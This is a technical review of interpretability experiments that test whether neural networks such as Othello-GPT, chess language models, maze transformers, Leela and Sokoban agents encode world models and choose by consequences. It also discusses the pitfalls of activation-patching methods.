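In the bridge example, a traveller who only goes to town can manage with two rules. But suppose other people can set the goal, and one of them offers two bets on the next 100 crossings. The traveller must commit in advance either to getting wet at most 20 times or to getting wet more than 20 times. If the traveller reliably picks the better bet, the choice shows whether the chance of flooding is above or below about 20%. Repeating the offer with other numbers narrows down the probability. The traveller's choices therefore contain an estimate of P(s′|s, a), even if they come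 from what looks like a direct policy that takes the goal as an extra input.

In the theorem, goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and the agent has a failure rate δ. This means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that takes only the agent's choices and produces an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

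√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error is 0.75 when the goal has n = 2 steps, which is useless. It falls to 0.075 when n is 101 and to 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Goal length matters more than reliability, since an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals with 10,001 steps must still encode that probability to within about 0.02. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, where a small absolute error can exceed the probability itself, so a traveller could qualify as highly capable without having learned about a flood that comes once in a thousand crossings.

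The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions.
- It always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- Its failure rate holds for every goal up to the maximum length, although the proof uses only n of them.

The result depends less on the last assumption than it appears to. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound uninformative. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability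 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, choose partly at random, or are less general.

This result seriously challenges the view that an agent could become broadly capable by only reacting to the present, but it doesn't show that a broadly capable agent chooses by consequences. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. One could extract accurate probabilities from this table, even though it would never compute an outcome.

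They also criticise editing experiments. Adapting sensibly to interventions already requires a causal model, they argue, so researchers who credit a network with a world model because its behaviour adapts sensibly to edits come close to assuming what they wanted to show. This criticism applies to any method that assumes sensible adaptation. It is weaker against the Othello experiments, which measured how well the output adapted and could have found that it adapted poorly, as they did for some simplified versions of the game.

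The theorem doesn't cover Othello-GPT, so it doesn't support the claim that the network looks ahead. Othello-GPT receives no goals, and it outputs probabilities where the theorem requires a definite choice. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true in Othello because discs never leave the board, so no position can recur.

A second theorem in the same paper is closer to the case of a next-token predictor. It shows that one can't infer anything useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach with its next action. The single trip across the bridge is such a task, so a traveller can get it right every time without revealing how likely a flood is. Next-token training also scores a model one step at a time. The match isn't exact, since predicting a token is different from steering towards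 a goal, and a model may need to represent a writer's plans to predict the writer's next word. But the first theorem derives a world model from a different kind of competence than low next-token error.

A general language model that follows instructions over many steps is a better candidate. The prompt supplies a goal, and the system's success over long tasks can be measured against the best possible result. To the extent that such a system achieves varied, long-term goals in a setting that roughly fits the theorem's assumptions, the theorem gives a reason to expect that its choices encode the consequences of its actions. The theorem treats the whole system as one policy, so this knowledge might be in the activations behind a single token or come from many steps of written reasoning. In the second case, an edit to one layer at one position could easily miss it.

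## Whether edits redirect choices as well as legal moves

The edits to Othello-GPT changed which moves the model treated as legal, but the model was trained on random games, which don't favor one legal move over another. The version trained on tournament games does favor some legal moves, but its internal representation of the board is too unreliable for a clean test. Chess games and mazes are better suited to this test because most legal moves in them are poor.

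When evaluating an edit to the model's world state, it matters whether the model's preferred option changed while the old one was still available, and whether a direct policy would have changed in the same way.

### Erasing a chess piece

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models read a game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), and learn to predict the next character. They are never given the rules, yet 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves, respectively, are legal. Memorization can't explain this, because by the tenth turn, each game in a sample of 100 had reached a sequence of moves that wasn't in the training data.

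A linear probe assigns each square one of 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour) and gets 99.6% of squares right in the larger model. Karvonen picks a piece the model is about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracts the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream at several layers. The text still describes a game in which the pawn is there. Karvonen then samples five moves from the edited model and checks whether they are legal on a board without the pawn. The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

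| Model | Null edit, altered board | Edited, altered board | Edited, real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The null edit scores badly because the unedited model usually moves the missing piece, so any edit that merely stopped it from doing that would have raised the score a lot. The last column shows that the edit also led the model to make newly legal moves. For the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. In Karvonen's example, the queen on D3 can move to C2 once the pawn there is removed.

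The chess edit was rougher than the best Othello edits. Erasing the C2 pawn also made the model's record of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for a suitable edit strength for each position, about 98% of moves were legal, so some of the failures come from using the same strength for every position.

The model's preferred move changed in these tests, but it had to, because the old one was no longer available. Karvonen measured whether the new move was legal, not whether it was good. A direct policy that imitates chess players could pass the same test, because it would only need to respond to the edited current state.

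### Is skill a goal, a style or an estimate?

Karvonen's second edit targeted the model's representation of player skill, not its representation of the board. A linear probe on the 16-layer model's activations can tell whether the players' Elo ratings are below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen's "skill vector" is the average activation over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The model played against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, with the vector added to the model's activations, subtracted from them or left out. Some games began from the usual position and others from a board reached by 20 random moves. Each figure covers 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

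| Model and starting board | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The often-quoted 2.6-fold gain is the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the standard position, the same model gained less than three percentage points.

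This edit clearly changed which legal moves the model picked, and the new moves were better. The vector brought out ability the model already had. The unedited model could have won far more often from the random boards, so it was not already choosing moves to win. The improvement alone does not show that the vector gave the model a goal of winning.

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model predicts the next move as if the players were weak. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, which supports this. The figure isn't conclusive, because the probe had only two classes and was trained on ordinary games, but it is consistent with the model estimating the players' skill. Such an estimate is useful for prediction because the most likely next move in a game between weak players is often a weak one. A fixed style of play would not have changed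 with the opening moves. The estimate seems to determine which style the model imitates.

Maia-2, a related chess network, still represents threats when given a low rating, but the moves it predicts do not respond to them. It takes the board and the players' ratings as input and predicts the move a human with that rating would make, so it is not a language model like Karvonen's. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and predicts the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

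Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final output layer to pick the best move. Its accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest rating band. Because the layer was retrained on correct answers, this result shows that the activations contain enough information to find the best move, but not that the original network was suppressing it. However, most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating and tested it on the lower ones.

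The rating also affects steps before the last one. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) used positions where a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) was the network's top move at every rating. Even so, the layers that mattered most for the fork shifted deeper with each of 18 increases in the rating.

None of this requires a model to predict the consequences of its moves. A direct policy can take the players' strength as an input and copy strong players when that strength is high and weak players when it is low. The skill vector would change that input, and the policy would win more games even though winning is not its goal.

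### Opening a passage in a maze

In a maze, how good a step is depends on where it eventually leads. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read a maze as text. The text lists the connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each, and then gives a start and a target. The model writes the path one cell at a time. The training mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from the start to the target.

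*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reported that linear probes can read a maze's layout from the activation at a single token, the one that marks where the path begins. But attempts to edit a model's internal maze along probe directions had failed, and Spies and colleagues found a likely reason. They examined two models of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry. In both, attention heads in the first layer gather information about a connection's two cells at the semicolon that follows it. Stan then marks the connection with two features, one specific to that connection and a generic one that appears at the semicolon for every connection. A probe's direction mixes the two, so pushing along it also disturbs the generic feature. Terry uses only one feature per connection.

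To separate such features, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. In the usual form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets how strongly training penalises active features. The lists for Stan and Terry have 2,048 entries, of which about 28 and 21 are active at a time. The autoencoder needs no labels, so the researchers afterwards trained decision trees to find the features that indicate each connection.

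They could then edit the model's representation of the maze. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model wrote the path that fits the altered maze.

Adding a connection worked better than removing one. For Stan, 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed. The removals are weak evidence about how Stan represents a maze, because those tests began with an extra connection in the text, and Stan breaks down on texts with more connections than it saw in training. But Spies and colleagues describe additions as consistently more effective, and suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possible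 explanation is that the cells of a deleted connection are still in the text, where later layers can read them again.

Adding connections is also a better test of choice than removing them. Removing a connection on the model's path blocks that path, much as an Othello edit makes a move illegal. Adding one to a fully connected maze creates a loop and leaves the old path open, so a model that switches to the new path has chosen it over one that still works.

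A direct policy might also have switched after this edit. The edit changes connections, which determine where a step leads, so it is more like flooding the far bank in the bridge example than any edit to an Othello board is. But connections are also part of the input and differ from maze to maze, so a network could learn to map a whole list of connections to the next step. That mapping would have to reflect how the connections join up many cells ahead, and the edit doesn't show whether the network does this by trying routes. Stan's successes are evidence against a mapping tied closely to the training examples. The edits gave Stan more connections than it had ever handled at once, and it sometimes followed them correctly, although it would have failed if the text had listed the same connections.

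### Leela's future moves

Leela, a chess engine, and the Sokoban agents discussed after it are not language models. Their training favours winning moves over moves that people are likely to play, so predicting consequences is more useful to them than to a language model.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network without the search. The network receives the current board and picks a move in a single pass, which it learned to do from the results of earlier searches. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not.

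In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent something important at h4 before either side has moved. Leela's transformer has one position for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could patch squares one at a time. They took the replacement activations from a run on a slightly altered board. They chose the alteration to have a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's.

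Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, by an average of 1.88. That is enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square where the two boards differed, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

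Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. One attention head carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Other heads match the movement of a particular piece, so a "rook head" links squares a rook could travel between. When the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela computes what a rook on h4 could do while the rook is still elsewhere.

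Here the edit targets the representation of a future move, and every first move stays legal. A policy that chose moves directly, without representing later ones, would have no such representation to disturb. It could still depend on h4, though, if it had learned a complicated pattern such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4". The results for particular pieces make this explanation less plausible but don't rule it out. The patch also only weakened Leela's preference for the correct move. A more convincing edit would make the network represent a different future and test whether it picks the first move leading there.

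Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on about 600 puzzles in which Leela gives substantial probability to two first moves, which begin lines A and B. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to begin with A, and vice versa. But Leela's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that weakens B will tend to strengthen A. The result therefore shows that Leela's preference for each first move depends on that move's continuation, but leaves open whether the network compares the two lines before its output.

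Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used sparse features to trace a newer Leela network and found that different candidate moves depend on largely parallel pathways. Model-based choice requires a value for each option and some way to take the largest. Separate pathways could supply the values, and the final step that turns scores into probabilities could favor the largest, so the network may not need to compare moves before that step.

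Cruz also found that the look-ahead extends to the fifth move and, weakly, to the seventh. The same attention head responds to similar patterns of squares whether at moves one to three or three to five, as expected of a reusable procedure. But the head's role varies a lot with the type of puzzle, and Cruz concludes that the results can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

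### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Even if Leela looks ahead, it does not always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into move predictions. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but the last layers replaced it with a quieter, safer move. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was apparently working.

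Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the boards after each of the two moves, this output rated the board after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. An agent that chose moves by evaluating the resulting boards would have played the correct move in those cases. The part of Leela that picks moves must do so without either board as input, and evidently it also relies on general heuristics that are sensible in most positions.

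Sandmann and colleagues then edited those habits by pushing the layer 13 activations in a direction that makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the dropped puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

This edit redirected choices without changing the board or the legal moves. But a direct policy that generally favors safe moves could respond to it in the same way. Most of the dropped puzzles require a sacrifice, so bolder play of any kind would solve more of them. In the general set, the edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than let through solutions the network had already found.

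### Changing a Sokoban player's plan

In Sokoban, a player moves through a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on this game by reinforcement learning. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what actions do.

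Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Together, these readings form a map of what the agent is going to do. The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the right direction to the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with adding random vectors of similar size.

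| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so these baselines are imprecise, but at layer 3 the gap is large for both kinds of level. The short route was open the whole time and was the better option, so the edit changed the agent's choice rather than its judgement about what is allowed. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent also formed a new plan along the rest of the long route, which they had not edited.

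A policy that reacts only to the present would have no plan to edit. But the edit changed the agent's plan, which is the result of its deliberation, if it deliberates. An agent can follow a plan whether the plan came from comparing outcomes or from copying another agent's, so following the edited plan doesn't show that the agent compares outcomes. Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every step, which gave the agent little chance to return to the better route.

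The evidence that the agent takes consequences into account comes mainly from how it builds its plans. Bush and colleagues show cases where it drafts a route that won't work and then replaces it. Its plans also become more accurate when it has to wait five steps before acting.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found individual channels that hold its planned moves. Editing the channels for box and agent movements changed the next action in 88.1% of cases. Some of the weights connecting these channels extend a planned path by one square in the direction of the move, which is part of a learned rule for where each action leads. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it. The network had trained on 10 × 10 grids, but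 strengthening the weights by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

A direct policy would not need weights like these. Of the networks compared here, the Sokoban players show the strongest evidence of choosing by consequences, but that evidence comes as much from the analysis of their weights as from the edits. To match the flood in the bridge example, an edit would have to change where a push leads and leave the agent to revise its own plan.

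Training a network to win doesn't always produce this kind of machinery. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach three small general-purpose language models to pick the best move in tic-tac-toe. The models improved a great deal, but in the best one, the activations came to separate boards mainly by how far the game had progressed, and only weakly by strategic situations such as needing to block the opponent. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, the models picked the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some boards have several equally good moves, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a player that consistently worked out the consequences should have done better.

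## Whether an edit tests what it claims to test

Every experiment described so far rests on the assumption that an edit changes a network's record of the world and that the rest of the network then responds as it normally would. But an edit may fail even if the network uses the state, because later layers can undo the change. An edit may also succeed through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary input.

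### A board that nothing depends on

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers on random games. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, picked a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe classified 90.8% of board squares correctly from the first layer of the eight-layer network, and it did about as well on one-layer networks.

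Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the networks used this board by taking a game with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with move B and, at a single layer, changed the activation to match the board after move A. They then compared the network's scores for the following move with the scores it gives when A is played. In the one-layer networks, the edit did not bring the two sets of scores closer, and the researchers conclude that these networks encode the board without using it. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did.

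The conclusion about one-layer networks may be too strong. After an edit to the output of the only layer, the one remaining step is the conversion into move scores, which is essentially a weighted sum and can't check a line of discs. The attention step could have assembled a rough board for the MLP step to use, and the edit would have come too late to affect either step. But the experiment shows that a probe can read a board at a point where no later step depends on it.

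The same is true near the top of the eight-layer network. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the probe was most accurate there, reading 99.5% of squares correctly. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network completes the board in its middle layers and works out the moves from it there, so it no longer uses the copy that remains at the top. This fits the finding by Brodjian and colleagues that replacing the whole activation stops working from the sixth layer onwards.

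Single-layer edits also worked less well late in the game, which Hazineh and colleagues attribute to the network switching to surface statistics. But Nanda and colleagues' edits, which changed every layer, did work after move 30. The late failures may therefore be due more to editing only one layer than to the network not using its internal board.

### Edits that later layers undo

Li and colleagues show this in one of their Othello cases. They changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but by the sixth, the probe read the original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc no longer changed back. Attention to earlier, unedited positions probably caused the reversion.

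General language models show a related effect called self-repair, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes as later components compensating when researchers disable earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when models recalled facts, disabling one attention layer caused another to contribute more. In the middle layers, this increase and a change in the MLP layers' contributions together restored about 70% of the score the correct word had lost. If the same held for an edit that should lower a word's score by 10 points, a researcher would measure a drop of only about 3.

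Self-repair seems to have no single mechanism that researchers could switch off before making an edit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined how neurons in a model's final MLP layer responded when the researchers disabled an attention head. In one case, the 1,000 most responsive neurons accounted for only about half of the total change, and many others contributed a little. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the edited state.

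### Writing the answer instead of the state

Repeating an edit at every layer prevents later layers from undoing it, but an edit in the last layers might raise the scores of certain moves directly, rather than through any computation about the board. Both Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues continue their edits into the last layers.

Evidence from Othello suggests that late edits don't write the moves directly. If they did, they should work best on their own, but Hazineh and colleagues found that edits confined to the last two layers did nothing. A fixed vector for D5 also couldn't write the right answer, because the moves that D5 makes legal depend on the discs around it.

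The objection is stronger when the edited fact and the correct output are the same thing. *Legible Failures* (2026) gave language models a text that set up six pairings, followed by 256 tokens of distracting, code-like material, and asked them to recall a pairing. Sometimes a model answered wrongly even though a probe could read the right pairing from its activations. The researchers then pushed the activation towards the average for the pairing the probe had read. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. But the edit may have worked by supplying the answer, since the pairing is also what the model has to output.

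*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) repeated this edit on training snapshots of Pythia-1.4B. At an early snapshot, the model got 298 of 400 questions wrong. When the researchers pushed the activation towards the known correct answer, the model got 239 of those 298 right, compared with only 56 when they pushed it towards the probe's reading. So an edit can often extract a correct answer from a network in which a probe finds little sign of it. By the end of training, the edit based on the probe corrected 66.8% of wrong answers, while an equally large push in a wrong direction corrected 7.7%. The direction of the push therefore affected the answers, but the researchers point out that the unedited model may not use that direction.

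### Activations that no input would produce

Patching can create an unnatural activation even when every number in it comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations for some state fill a circle of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such patches eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape. They also find that three common kinds of edit, including adding an average difference, do so in practice.

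An edit that pushes activations outside their natural range does no harm if later layers ignore the directions in which it does so. Otherwise it can mislead, as Grant and colleagues showed with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network output A. This appears to confirm how the network recognizes A, but for one of the two B inputs, the output changes only because the edit activates a unit that stays at zero for every natural input of either class. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in one context and an unrelated class C in another.

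This problem is most severe for unreachable Othello boards, since no game produces the matching activations. But an accidental pathway would be unlikely to give exactly the right moves on many such boards, and the edits worked about as well on reachable boards. For reachable boards, researchers can also run the model on a real game that ends in the altered position and measure how far the edited activation is from the one that game produces.

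Grant and colleagues recommend reporting this distance and testing each edit in a range of contexts. In an artificial task, they also penalized the distance while searching for directions to edit. This cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, and the resulting edits worked better on examples unlike those used in the search. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

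### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a specific way for a patch to succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. The number h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h₂ could change the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero.

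When x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Replacing h₃ with its value from a run with x = 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead changes their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5, although the network doesn't normally use this diagonal to copy its input. This happens because the variation in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, activates h₂, which is normally dormant.

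Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to somebody, the model supplies the name "Mary". The researchers searched for a single direction that makes the model behave as though the names had appeared in the opposite order, which should make it answer "John". The first figure in the table is the average drop in the model's preference for the correct name. A drop of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

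| What they patched | Drop in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction inside an MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

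If the MLP carried the order of the names, patching all of it should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction, but the effect disappeared. A direction inside an MLP can easily work by accident. This MLP holds 3,072 numbers, which the next step compresses to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on what follows. The researchers still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

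In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They apply the table's test, which removes the disconnected part, to the genuine direction h₃ in the small network. The output then rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

Their calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas the usual patching formula rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading diagonal. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the result depends on the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for the small network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal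 the genuine direction.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they regard a patch that changes only 4.2% of its answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as roughly halving the model's preference, yet change no answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half still matters.

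The two groups nevertheless agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues' own search changed 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP. The Othello edits change the residual stream, and everything the network adds at a position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the edit at that point. Nanda and colleagues also took their directions from a probe trained to read the board, not from a search for directions that change the moves, which tends to find dormant pathways. Both facts make dormant pathways an unlikely explanation of the Othello results, though neither rules it out.

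### Whether an edit lasts

The Othello experiments edit the model's internal board at the last position and score only the move that comes next. They don't test whether an edited board that produces one correct set of moves lasts until the move after that.

Return to the game E3, D3, C4, with D5 edited from white to black. Suppose White now plays F3, which is legal on both boards. On the real board this captures E3 and E4, but on the edited board it captures only E3, because D5 no longer holds a white disc at the far end of the other line. The two boards now differ at D5 and E4, and Black's legal moves are different:

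| Board after F3 | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Real | C5, D2, D6, E2, E6, F2, F4 |
| Edited | C2, D2, E2, F2, G2 |

To predict Black's move, the network computes a new column of activations at the F3 position. If the program recomputes everything from the text, the edit is lost. If it reuses stored activations from earlier positions, as programs often do to save time, the edited activations at C4 remain available. But the positions for E3 and D3 are unedited, and so are the early layers at C4 if the edit began at layer 4. The network would therefore build its new board largely from the real transcript, and would probably favour the moves in the first row.

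Two studies from 2026 test whether edits last in learned simulators, not language models. These simulators are networks that predict how a physical scene or a video game will develop, using each prediction as input for the next.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained networks to predict the motion of two objects that can collide. Each network carries a vector of 192 numbers from step to step. They changed this vector once to represent a different velocity for one object, then let the network run for 12 more steps without new observations. Edits confined to four dimensions passed both with and without collisions in two of three newly trained networks. In the third, they met all the criteria in only 71% of trials without a collision, too few to pass. Edits of the same size in random directions passed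 in none of the three.

These networks had trained on examples of objects whose velocity suddenly changed, which may have made them easier to edit. They also can't reread earlier input, because everything they retain about the scene is in the vector that the researchers changed.

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three simulators that generate images: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. Each had to predict the game Crafter, a pole balancing on a cart (Cartpole) and the platform game CoinRun. The researchers let a simulator generate four frames unaided, then replaced an activation in the fifth frame with the activation the simulator computes from the real image. This edit corrects an error, whereas the Othello edits introduce a counterfactual. The simulator then generated eight more frames without further help. The table gives the improvement over an unedited run, in points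 out of 100, for the edited frame and the average for the next eight.

| Simulator | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.23, then 10.76 | 5.97, then 9.01 | 7.62, then 4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.71, then 1.24 | 0.52, then 0.92 | 1.06, then 1.20 |
| STORM | 8.32, then 3.62 | 12.05, then 8.90 | 6.17, then 3.35 |

The correction had some lasting benefit in all nine cases, but in five the benefit shrank as the researchers looked further ahead. In one CoinRun example, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so about a third of the gain remained. In other cases, such as DIAMOND on Cartpole, the benefit grew.

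Yao and colleagues also reset parts of the simulator to their unedited values one step after an edit, to trace which parts carried its effect forward. In DIAMOND, the newest image carried most of the effect. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried it, and in STORM, both the newest prediction and the stored history did. An Othello move carries much less information about an edit than an image does, because an image of an altered scene shows the alteration, while the token F3 names one square and contains nothing about D5.

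Training an edit for its later effects helped somewhat. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of one type of edit, one optimized for the edited frame and the other for the four frames after it. The second version did better in three of nine cases on the edited frame, but in six of nine between 17 and 24 steps later.

### What to compare an edit with

Before editing anything, Liu and Chen showed their networks the altered velocity as an ordinary observation and checked that the networks could predict what came next. In the newly trained networks, at least 92.2% of trials passed in every version of this check. Without the check, a failed edit might only mean that the network can't predict the altered world. Researchers can run the same check for a reachable Othello board by giving the model a game that leads to it.

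A null edit shows what would have happened anyway, but not whether the content of an edit mattered. Liu and Chen found this when they tried to change an object's position instead of its velocity. The edited networks met the target for later predictions, but so did networks with no edit and networks with a random edit of the same size. The position edit also failed the comparison with an edit aimed at the wrong object. In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, random vectors also sometimes sent the agent along the longer route. The random-edit control is less important in Othello, because a random edit is unlikely to produce exactly the right set of legal moves.

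Researchers should also count the correct answers that an edit spoils. At the early snapshot of Pythia-1.4B, the edit based on the probe's reading repaired 56 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, so the edit must have spoiled more answers than it repaired. In *Legible Failures*, 64% to 97% of correct answers stayed correct after the edit, depending on the model.

The strength and direction of an edit need testing on examples that were not used to choose them. Yao and colleagues also fitted ten types of edit that had to estimate the correction without the activation computed from the real image. Of the 90 combinations of edit, simulator and task, 68 did worse on new examples than on those used to select the settings, and 25 went from helpful to harmful.

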